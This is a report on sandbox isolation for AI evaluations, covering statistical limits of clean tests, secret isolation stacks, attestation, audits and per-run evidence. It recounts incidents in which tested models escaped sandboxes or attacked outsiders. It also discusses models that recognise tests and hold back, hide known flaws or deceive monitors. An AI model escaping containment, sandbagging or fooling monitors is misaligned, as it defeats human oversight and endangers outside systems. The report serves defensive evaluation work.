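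The intervals would also be too long, as with annual firewall reviews, because an evaluator can finish a whole round of tests between two checks. PCI DSS requires another test after a change, but that doesn't help if someone opened the connection by accident and nobody knows.

In the summer of 2026, the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on a possible revision of PCI DSS, which was still at its June 2024 version. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council asks whether any requirements need attention because of AI.

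According to the council's own guidance, a penetration test that finds nothing typically reflects the tester's shortcomings rather than good security. That is reasonable for a test of a whole company, where there is nearly always something to find, but less convincing for a segmentation test, which is meant to confirm that a single boundary works. A clean result there could mean that the boundary does work, but its value as evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find a flaw if one existed.

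### The limit from n clean trials

Suppose the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of containing an escape. The probability that one run contains no escape is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* runs contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the 95% upper limit, set that probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

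| Independent trials, all clean | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 5 | 45% | Not usable |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could be zero or close to 1%, so the upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for combining the result with other information, and warn that using the upper limit in later calculations to be conservative can have the opposite effect. For a sandbox, that information might include a sound design or a recent kernel flaw.

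A small sample of transcripts is very unlikely to include a rare event. Suppose an attack on an outsider occurs once in 10,000 runs (Irregular put its own rate below that) and a reviewer reads 25 randomly chosen transcripts. The chance that at least one contains an attack is 1 − 0.9999^25, or about 0.25%. The reviewer would have to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding an attack.

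Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs. Someone picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 15,400 of them for an even chance of seeing at least one of the six.

These calculations assume that whoever reads the transcripts recognises every escape. If the reader notices only half of them, the upper limit on the escape rate is about twice as high, so 300 clean transcripts would support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. An evaluator's report should therefore give the number of runs and the method used to check them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero events if the report omits the denominator or the rounding rule.

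### Thousands of runs with one configuration

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs in an evaluation have much in common. An evaluator may start 10,000 sandboxes from the same template. If the template leaves the internet connection open, it is open in all 10,000.

Reading transcripts is a slow way to discover an internet connection, because a transcript shows the connection only if the model uses it. A single connection attempt from one of the machines would reveal the fault at once, even though thousands of transcripts may look normal. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating all internet paths before the evaluations would have helped expose the problem sooner.

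A boundary test that finds nothing on one machine is evidence about other machines only if they have the same settings. Irregular's chief executive said that the isolation guards were wrong for specific tests, so a check on some other test might have found nothing. The evaluator therefore needs to check every distinct configuration. If the settings vary from run to run, a program can compare all of them with the design, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on a sample.

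Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for trials that resemble each other. If *n* trials come in groups of size *m*, and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 25, even a mild correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 29% of *n*.

Runs that share a template have the same network setting, so the correlation between them is 1. If an evaluator checks the connection in 30,000 runs, 10,000 from each of three templates, the effective number of trials is three. The evaluator then knows a lot about those three templates but very little about how often it gets templates wrong. With *n* = 3 and no faults found, the upper limit on that rate is 63%, which gives little reason to skip the check on a fourth template.

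An unknown flaw in shared software has the same effect. Any vulnerability in the package service would be in every copy of the sandbox, and a model that learns to exploit it in one run could do so in any other. Ten thousand runs without an escape may only mean that no model has found the flaw yet, so they aren't 10,000 separate confirmations that the service is secure.

Extra layers of isolation can also share a weakness. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If the failures were independent, the controls would fail together 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, that rate could be as high as 10%, because the second control might fail whenever the first does. For example, if one settings file selects both the sandbox runtime and the network rules, a single bad edit could remove both.

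### From "no escape found" to "no escape possible"

An evaluator that has tested its boundary may want to argue as follows:

1. Testers tried to escape from the sandbox and failed.
2. The testers were at least as capable as the model.
3. They made a full effort.
4. They attacked the same configuration that the model will run in.
5. They had at least as much time and as many attempts as the model will have.
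6. Therefore, the model cannot escape.

Even if all the premises are true, they support at most the conclusion that an escape is unlikely, because finding a vulnerability involves luck and two equally skilled testers may look in different places. How unlikely an escape is depends on how well each premise holds.

The premise about capability is hard to establish because evaluators run these tests partly to find out how capable the model is. Penetration testers have professional experience, but they may not be stronger attackers than the model. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that frontier models can identify and exploit known weaknesses in container sandboxes.

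Counting a human tester's attempts doesn't help much here because, as Kaur points out, a hundred attempts that are each informed by the one before make up a single trial. With *n* = 1, the formula gives a limit of 95%, which is too high to be useful. Five separate teams starting from scratch would lower it only to 45%.

A skilled test that finds nothing can still be strong evidence of isolation, depending on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sandbox has a flaw the model could exploit. If the testers would find such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean result reduces that chance to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance only falls to about 44%.

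An evaluator can partly measure that probability. Kaur recommends a positive control, in her case a reference model known to have the capability being tested. The equivalent for a sandbox would be a copy with a deliberate weakness, such as an outdated kernel or an open port. The evaluator would give this copy to the testers without telling them it had been weakened. If they miss the weakness, their clean result on the real sandbox is only weak evidence of isolation. Finding it shows that they can detect that sort of weakness, though perhaps not a new flaw in the hypervisor.

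The configuration premise can fail if the evaluator tests the wrong system, or changes the right one after testing it. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. Those tests couldn't have revealed the open connection at Irregular, however good they were, because they were run on Anthropic's sandboxes.

To deal with later changes, Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the configuration it came from and the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, and a minor one requires a retest. Nobody has validated the scheme in practice, but it is more discriminating than an annual test. Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't model the combined effect of many small patches, each too minor to require a retest.

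Evaluators are most likely to overlook the premise about time and attempts. A penetration test may involve a few people for a few weeks, whereas a model may get thousands of runs. Suppose a supervised attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. In 25 attempts, the evaluator has about a 2.5% chance of seeing an escape. If the model then tried equally hard in 10,000 real runs, it would escape about ten times on average.

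After 300 clean attempts, the upper limit on the escape rate is about 1% per attempt, which is consistent with up to 100 escapes in 10,000 equally determined runs. To bring that figure below one, the evaluator would need more than 30,000 clean attempts, three times the number of real runs. Most real runs wouldn't involve a determined effort to escape, so the actual risk should be lower. But an evaluator who relies on this is relying on the model's behaviour as well as on the sandbox.

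### A model that holds back

Using the tested model as the attacker ensures that the attacker is as capable as the model the sandbox must contain, but the model might recognise the test and deliberately fail. A clean result would then reflect the model's choice, and the sandbox could still have a flaw that the model knows about.

More attempts don't necessarily help. If a model holds back inconsistently, one full-effort attempt among hundreds could expose the flaw. But Kaur notes that a model might adopt a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, in which case repeated attempts would add almost nothing to the first. Planting a weakness for the model to find only partly solves this, because a model that is holding back could report the easy planted weakness and omit a harder one.

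A clean test can also mislead when the model has no such strategy. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. According to its September update, it has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution. The earlier tests examined the models' behaviour, not the sandbox boundary, but they show how a model can pass tests that don't include the situation in which it later fails.

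The best reply to the objection is that other evidence of isolation doesn't depend on the model's effort. Human testers have no reason to overlook a flaw for the model's benefit, and a connection test gives the same result however the model behaves. The evaluator could also use another developer's model as the attacker, though that model might also hold back.

A design review doesn't depend on finding the flaw either, as the case of OpenAI's package service showed. Reviewers assume the model has taken over a component and work out what it could reach from there. If a package mirror has no internet access, no credentials and no route to other sandboxes, a model that exploits a vulnerability in it gains very little.

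These replies work less well against a model that is better than the human testers at finding flaws and willing to hide what it can do. The testers could miss a flaw that the model finds, and the model wouldn't report it. A design review limits the damage from a flaw in any component that the reviewers thought to treat as compromised, but they may overlook a component. An evaluator that takes this possibility seriously would also have to watch the real runs and be able to stop them.

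## How outsiders can check an isolation stack that is partly secret

The cloud provider, the evaluator and the developer each withhold some details of the systems that confine a tested model, often for good reasons, so hardly anyone can review the whole path from the model's first command to the internet. Outsiders can still check a good deal, but how much depends on who they are and which part of the isolation claim is in doubt.

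### What each party withholds

Cloud providers publish outlines of their hypervisors but usually not the code. AWS, for example, describes the three main components of its Nitro System: cards that handle input and output separately from the main processor, a security chip that protects the firmware, and a deliberately small hypervisor. A reader can learn from this description what each component is for, but not whether it has a flaw.

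Evaluators withhold details of their networks, their test tasks and the software that runs the tests. At METR, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR publishes the code for its agents (the programs that let a model act on its own), but for each evaluation it makes a secret copy that only the people working on that evaluation can open. An outsider who reads the public version can't tell what changed in the copy.

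Developers keep their models' architecture, training methods and safeguards confidential, and usually their contracts with evaluators too. Those contracts may specify whether a sandbox should have internet access. Anthropic blamed Irregular's open connection on both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding, and an outsider would need the agreed specification to judge how much each contributed. Neither company appears to have published it.

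*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this kind of conflict formally. *P*_M is the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these two sets overlap, and it is mutual if the evaluator's private information, *P*_E, also overlaps with what the owner needs to know, *R*_M.

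A developer needs assurance that the evaluator's security is sound and may want to watch the tests to get it, but it might then see the test questions. Most tests already carry this risk because evaluators access the model through the developer's own interface, where the developer could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain such data. Bucknall and colleagues consider it unclear whether evaluators get that promise or could verify that the developer keeps it.

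Evidence about isolation is easier to share than the evaluation questions, because the type of sandbox runtime, the network rules and the result of a connection test reveal little about those questions. A list of permitted websites or installed software may reveal more.

The table shows who can usually see what, though contracts or laws can change any entry. The auditor is the accounting firm that examines the evaluator.

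| Information | Developer | Auditor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor code and the provider's internal tests | No | No, if the audit carves out the cloud provider | Only with legal powers over the provider | An outline of the design |
| Cloud provider's SOC 2 report | If it is a customer and accepts confidentiality terms | Possibly, through the evaluator | Possibly, on request | A short summary |
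| Evaluator's SOC 2 report | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | Rarely, though METR published its own |
| Sandbox settings and network design | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the audit's scope requires | Only by agreement or legal power | Little, though METR documents Hawk's defaults |
| Test tasks and answers | Some, if it records traffic to its model | Seldom | Seldom | Some, often after the tests |
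| Model architecture and safeguards | Yes | No | Some, depending on the law | Selected facts |
| Contract between developer and evaluator | Yes | Usually the security terms | Only by agreement or legal power | No |

The regulator's entries are the least certain. Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. That power concerns the developer's model, so it may not extend to inspecting an outside evaluator's sandbox.

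### When secrecy helps

A published network map can help attackers. According to METR (2026), the people who probed its systems in May scanned newly deployed services. A list of METR's internal services would have saved them time. Charnock and colleagues warn of security risks when third parties learn about a company's security architecture. They add that evaluators who work for several developers may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

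Secrecy also protects the tests. If task files end up in a model's training data, its later scores may reflect memory instead of ability. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected official tests from details such as steering wheel position and changed how the emission controls worked. Similarly, a model that had read a full description of an evaluator's sandbox might recognise it and hold back during a boundary test.

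The main argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing the whole system is slow, and the army may not know that the enemy has a copy of it.

A sandbox's closest equivalent to a key is a credential, such as the token that lets the runner call the model. The runtime, the network rules and the list of reachable services are part of the design. A sandbox that a model could escape just by knowing the design is already unsafe, because the model might work out the design itself. It can run commands inside the sandbox for hours, and the evaluator may start thousands of runs. In AISI's experiment, an agent inferred part of the institute's cloud infrastructure this way.

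Kerckhoffs's principle allows evaluators to keep a sound design private, and the secrecy may slow an attacker down, but an evaluator shouldn't count that secrecy as one of its barriers. METR suspects that whoever stole its key in March found the researcher's machine by looking through recently registered websites, perhaps in public lists of security certificates, which would not have required anyone to leak the address.

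Outside researchers can also find flaws before attackers do. For example, METR paid a bounty to a researcher who reported a bug in its database query tool, which attackers had only probed in passing. This is a good argument for inviting researchers to look for flaws, but a weaker one for publishing designs, since the attackers could have found the bug first.

Evaluators have strong reasons to keep credentials, unrepaired flaws, test answers and the identities of unreleased models secret. They have little reason to hide the type of runtime and the default network rules, which METR already publishes for Hawk. The exact list of escape attempts in a boundary test falls in between, and the evaluator should probably share it with an auditor in confidence.

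### Restricted reports and public summaries

Auditors restrict who may use a SOC 2 report, partly because readers need some knowledge to interpret it. In the letter included in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the auditor restricts use to METR's management, its current and prospective customers and business partners, practitioners who serve them, and regulators. The auditor expects these readers to understand such matters as the limits of internal controls. METR published the report, so anyone can read the opinion, although the auditor didn't write it for the public.

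Amazon's rules are stricter. Customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the company's SOC 2 report, according to AWS's *SOC*, a page of answers about its audits. An evaluator that rents machines from Amazon and finds a worrying exception in the report may therefore not be free to show that passage to the developer whose model it is about to test.

The public gets the SOC 3 report, which companies can distribute freely, according to AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023). It leaves out the detailed tests and the specific controls, according to *What is the SOC 3 Report?*, a note from the accounting firm GBQ. Someone who wants to know whether an evaluator blocks outbound connections needs both. A SOC 3 report would be more useful if the evaluator had made isolation one of its principal commitments, because the public could then see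 that an auditor had judged the controls against that commitment.

An evaluator in METR's position would need a SOC 2 Type 2 examination before it could publish a SOC 3 report, however. *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, a note from another accounting firm, Sensiba, describes the SOC 3 as a summarised version of a Type 2 report.

All these reports cover periods that have already ended. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announces reports for the year ending 31 March 2026, so they don't cover the July incidents. The next SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 September, and Amazon expects to issue such reports in late November. Just before then, the newest audited evidence is almost eight months old.

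Companies cover the months since their last audit report with a bridge letter, in which management typically states that its controls haven't materially changed. AWS updates its letter every month. The letter is useful because a company would have to make a false statement to hide a major change, but it doesn't include an auditor's opinion on those months.

Product certification is divided in a similar way, between a public security target and a technical report that may be confidential.

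### Confidential reviews with published conclusions

Some reviewers examine confidential material and publish only their conclusions. The terms of the review determine how much readers can rely on those conclusions. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations, all covered by non-disclosure agreements.

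METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside developers' own companies might start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about their models and internal monitoring, and each decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text.

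METR acknowledges the remaining weaknesses. A company could leave silently at any point before approving its information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

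An unannounced withdrawal would be especially damaging in a review of sandboxes, because an evaluator whose sandbox leaked would have the strongest reason to withdraw. The review should therefore name its participants at the start and announce any withdrawal.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an isolation failure, the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July and that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. But they set out to understand the agents' behaviour, so their findings are not an opinion on the security of OpenAI's sandboxes.

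Whoever commissions a review can also narrow what it examines. Amazon requested NCC Group's review of the Nitro System, and Redford and Kuan focused on specific claims Amazon had made about the security of Nitro's programming interfaces.

METR's (2025) review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic lists the kinds of evidence that Anthropic included in the public version, so readers know which parts of the argument they can examine themselves. An evaluator could do the same for its sandbox by listing which settings it has published and which only the reviewer saw.

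### Open code, private settings

AISI publishes the source code of Inspect and, according to METR's SOC 2 report, developed the platform that METR operates. Anyone can read how Inspect passes commands to a sandbox, look for bugs and run the same code. Evaluators that share a framework benefit from each other's fixes, although a flaw in it may affect all of them.

A reader of the public code can't tell what an evaluator has changed in its own copy or what its settings files allow. To connect the public code to a particular test, outsiders need evidence of which version ran and with what settings.

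Automated checks may score the hidden parts as working without testing them. LatticeFlow AI, which publishes technical checks for AI systems, has one that covers root privileges and file access in the sandboxes of Claude's managed agents. If the sandbox runs in the cloud, the check gives both measures the full score of 1, on the grounds that the platform enforces the boundary from outside. If the customer hosts the sandbox, the check returns an error, because only a penetration test could verify the isolation. A cloud sandbox would still score 1 if its boundary had a serious flaw, so the error is arguably more informative.

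### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation can connect reviewed code to a running machine. A trusted component records which software started and signs the record, so that someone elsewhere can check it. AWS (2026) dates the introduction of attestation for its rented virtual machines to 2025. Designs vary, but the process usually works like this:

1. The machine starts from a small piece of trusted code that its user can't change.
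2. Before running the next program, that code computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Each program then measures the one after it.
3. A security chip, or a virtual version of one, adds each fingerprint to a running record. If the record is *r* and the new fingerprint is *m*, the new record is *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function. Software can add to the record, but can't remove an earlier entry without restarting the machine.
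4. The person checking, such as the developer, sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with the record, using a private key that the software can't read.
5. The developer verifies the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent and compares the record with an approved value. The random number prevents someone from replaying an old answer.

The approved value ideally comes from code that several people have reviewed and compiled independently with identical results. Some of the code could stay secret if an auditor read it under a non-disclosure agreement and published only the fingerprint of the version it examined. The developer could then withhold its unreleased model from an evaluator until the sandbox's machine produced a matching record.

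If the chip and its maker are trustworthy, a match proves which measured software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. OpenAI's package service could have passed attestation every day despite its unknown vulnerability, because the approved code would have contained it too. A model that takes over a running program may also leave the start-up record unchanged.

Attestation might not have caught Irregular's open connection either. Cloud providers store many network rules outside the virtual machine, so an engineer can open a connection without changing the machine's fingerprint. An evaluator could include the sandbox's settings file in the measurements so that the developer would know what the file contained, but someone would still have to try a connection to check whether the network matched the file.

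The signed record also describes only the machine that produced it. An evaluator might attest a well-configured machine and then, by mistake, run the model's commands on a different one. In Hawk, the runner calls the model from outside the sandbox, so a developer that checked only the runner would learn nothing about the machine where the commands run.

### Confidential computing protects the wrong side

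Cloud providers often offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. Confidential computing is usually meant to protect a guest from its host. A hospital, for example, might want to process patient records on a rented machine without letting the cloud provider read them. AWS claims that its staff's maintenance tools cannot access customer data on Nitro servers. It also offers Nitro Enclaves, separate environments that shield data from the customer's own operators and software.

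An AI evaluation has the opposite problem, because the guest is the suspected attacker and the host needs protection. Encrypting the guest's memory doesn't stop the guest from exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. It could also prevent the evaluator from monitoring the model with software on the host.

Enclaves are more useful for the trusted components around the model. An evaluator could keep the egress proxy's credentials in an enclave, so that a model that took over the proxy's machine couldn't read them directly. The model might still get the enclave to use the credentials on its behalf. Some enclaves also restrict the software inside them. A Nitro Enclave, for example, has no network connection of its own. An evaluator that relied on this restriction would need separate evidence for it, since a guarantee of confidentiality doesn't cover it.

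Enclaves might also ease the mutual privacy problem. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that used one to protect both the model and the test, but it could only run benchmarks, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that such enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

Bucknall and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The auditing proposals they review protect the model but assume its owner can see the whole audit, so they don't keep the evaluator's tests private. Neither technique would by itself show that a sandbox's network is closed.

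### Can anyone audit a secret stack?

A sceptic might make the following argument:

1. Checking isolation requires full knowledge of the design.
2. An auditor can't obtain that knowledge if the design is secret.
3. If the public can't repeat an audit, it has no reason to believe the result.
4. Therefore, nobody can usefully audit a secret stack.

Outsiders can find many configuration faults without knowing the full design, but secrecy makes it harder to check the isolation mechanism and the connected services. A tester who knew nothing about Irregular's hypervisor could have discovered the open connection from inside the sandbox. When a tester finds nothing, the result is stronger evidence of isolation if the tester knew the design, because someone who knows where the weak points are likely to be is more likely to find a flaw. Reviewers also can't work out what a model would gain by taking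 over a package mirror unless they know what the mirror can reach.

Auditors can often see things that the public can't, because an evaluator can let them inspect its network settings under a non-disclosure agreement or watch a boundary test in a secure room. But the evaluator can't give them access to Amazon's hypervisor. Amazon's own auditor may be able to examine the relevant controls, so the two audits together could cover more of the stack than either would alone. For this to work, the evaluator has to state what it assumes about Amazon, including that Amazon keeps virtual machines separate, which is missing from METR's list. Someone then has to confirm that Amazon's audit covered those assumptions.

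The public can't inspect the settings and has to decide whether to trust the people who did. But it can ask whether their review covered the practices Anthropic has published, which it asks of organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. These practices include no internet access by default and a configuration check before every evaluation.

Readers have little reason to trust a bare statement that an unnamed expert found the sandbox secure. A published conclusion deserves more trust if readers know who paid for the review, which configurations the reviewers examined and when, what they weren't allowed to see, and whether the evaluator could remove findings or cancel publication. An evaluator can disclose all of this without revealing a credential, a test question or a partner's unreleased model.

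## Evidence gathered for each evaluation run

An evaluator can build a sandbox for one model, change the network rules for another the next day and delete everything within the week. The accountant who signs the evaluator's annual SOC 2 report gives an opinion on the organisation's controls, perhaps after sampling a few past cases, but has probably never seen the network rules used for a particular run.

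A developer that wants to know whether its model stayed confined needs evidence from the runs themselves. A run is one attempt by a model at one task, often in a sandbox that exists only for that attempt.

This evidence is hard to collect later. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports one difficulty identified there: AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator who repeats a run may not see the incident again. The original sandbox is also usually deleted after the run. This is good security because a model can't leave anything behind for the next run, but it also destroys any evidence that nobody copied.

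### What to record

The first evidence to gather for each run is its exact configuration. The evaluator should read the settings from the running system, because a template file may omit one and leave an unsafe default in effect. The record should cover the sandbox runtime and its version, network rules, shared directories, credentials, reachable services, the model version and which safeguards are off.

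Just before the model starts, a program inside the sandbox tries to connect to several outside addresses, the cloud's metadata service and a neighbouring sandbox, then stores the results with the time. The results cover only those connections at that moment. If an engineer changes a network rule an hour later, the stored results won't reflect the change, so long runs need repeated checks.

The gateway that carries the sandbox's traffic keeps an egress log and sends it to storage the model can't reach. The log should include refused connections, because they show that the model tried to reach an address and the rule blocked it. METR's proxy log can lose lines. Numbering the entries would reveal any gaps, though it wouldn't recover the missing lines.

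The evidence should include each monitor alert and what the staff decided about it. If there are no alerts, either nothing happened or the monitor was off. The evaluator can tell which by periodically sending the monitor a harmless forbidden action and recording whether it raises an alert.

Finally, someone other than the test's author has to give written approval for any exception to the design, including a reason and an expiry time. This lets a client tell whether the evaluator left an opening on purpose or by mistake.

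### What Anthropic and three governments ask for

Between the end of August and mid-November 2026, Anthropic and government bodies in the UK, the US and Australia published practices for containing models during tests. None of the four documents is law.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices. The practices apply in full to partners that run cyber evaluations in their own sandboxes, and Anthropic says it follows them internally. Evaluators can refuse, but Anthropic decides which organisations get access to the models.

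AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the institute's own work after its July incident. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most evaluation activity.

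On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including outside evaluators.

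The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, then published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The publication focuses on higher-risk tests, such as those where a model can execute code or has reduced safeguards.

| Document | Whom it addresses | Does it ask for outside auditors? | Does it specify evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 August | Partners that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards | No | No, though its checks and monitors would generate some |
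| AISI, 1 October | AISI itself | Not among its three commitments | Its commitments concern access, monitoring and test design |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Yes | Yes, including the properties logs should have |
| ASD, 12 November | Organisations that test models' cyber capabilities | Not among its key actions | Its key actions concern conduct, such as testing shutdown procedures |

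The documents differ on internet access. Anthropic's default is to allow none. The sandbox may connect only to the model's interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. The American agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses "where possible", with a monitored gateway for any access the test requires. A sandbox that could reach one code-hosting site might satisfy the agencies' recommendation but would depart from Anthropic's default.

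Anthropic also wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. But one evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, so an evaluator could check once and still comply, even if somebody changed the network rules between runs. The American practices include a risk assessment before work starts, though Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, notes that one assessment can cover several runs.

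The American requirements are stricter after an incident. Before restarting, an organisation should confirm that its monitors, logs, egress lists, permission restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A program could do most of the first check before every run, so there is little reason to wait for an incident.

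Anthropic and the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call for attempts to break the controls. Under Anthropic's practices, the tested model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it gets out, it should stop and report the escape. The agencies want humans to attack the controls too, which helps because a model may hold back. They would use AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

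Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to complete a task when its target is offline. The evaluator could prove that a task is solvable by keeping a solution that worked in the same environment.

Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than stating that the model has no access. If someone leaves the network open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

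During a run, Anthropic expects a monitor to follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity. Evaluators tell the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can end a run that exceeds that scope and alert a human. The American agencies want the model, the harness (the software that runs the test), the host and the network monitored. They also advise organisations to treat the model's outputs as possible attacks on the monitor. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

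Most of this guidance describes good conduct but not how an outsider could confirm it. An evaluator could follow all of Anthropic's practices without keeping a record that it had verified its configuration. The American agencies are more specific. According to Green, they want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator could reconstruct what an agent did, the tools it called and its reasoning. After an incident, they also want organisations to preserve the environment, the sandbox and network logs, and any actions the controls rejected.

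An organisation can preserve only what it was already recording, though, so detailed logging has to be routine.

The American agencies also recommend that independent external auditors and evaluators assess an organisation's protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. An auditor could approve these protocols without examining the records of any run, unless the engagement also covers individual runs.

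### A file for 1,000 runs

In this illustration, an evaluator has 60 hours to test an unreleased model's hacking skills. It plans 1,000 runs, 250 from each of four sandbox templates. No template permits internet access, but the fourth can fetch software from a local package mirror. The evaluator reaches the model through the developer's interface. The table lists what the evaluator's evidence file might contain.

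| Record | Who produces it | Who could falsify it | Part of the isolation claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed specification of the test environment, permitted routes and their purposes | Developer and evaluator, who each keep a signed copy | Neither could do so alone | Scope |
| Register of all runs | Evaluator's scheduling software | An engineer who starts a run by hand and leaves it out | Scope and continuity |
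| Settings in force for each run | A program that reads them from the cluster and the cloud account | A platform administrator | Configuration |
| Network checks before and during each run | A program inside the sandbox | A platform administrator, or the model once it has started | Configuration and continuity |
| Escape attempts on each template | Human testers and the tested model | Testers who exaggerate their effort, or a model that holds back | Mechanism |
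| Inventory of the package mirror and gateway, with their versions, credentials and connections | The team that operates them | That team, by omission | Connected services |
| Egress log | The gateway | A gateway administrator, or a model that takes over the gateway | Configuration, connected services and continuity |
| Cloud provider's log of network connections | The cloud provider | The provider. The evaluator could also turn the log off | Configuration and continuity |
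| Alerts and the decision on each | The monitor and the staff on duty | Staff who dismiss a real alert, or a model that deceives the monitor | Continuity |
| Approved exceptions | A security officer who did not write the test | An officer who signs after the event and backdates the approval | Configuration |

The tested model appears several times in the third column. It may have full privileges inside the sandbox, so it could fake any network check that runs there after it has started. The evaluator could instead run these checks from a twin sandbox, which has the same settings but no model in it. Checks from the twin would miss a change that affected only the original, but the record of the settings in force should show such a change if the program rereads the settings during the run.

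The evaluator supplies most of the file and has an interest in a clean result, so it might leave out an embarrassing run. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the register with records that other people hold. Every run has to call the model, and the developer can count those calls. If the evaluator labels each call with a run number, the developer needs only the run numbers and times for this comparison, and doesn't have to read the test questions.

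Suppose the register lists 1,000 runs, but the developer's records contain 1,003 run numbers. The evaluator investigates and finds that a researcher started the three extra runs by hand while fixing a broken task. Those runs have no network check, and the researcher may have relaxed the settings to make the task work. They may well be the three most important runs in the evaluation, and nobody would have found them by sampling from the register.

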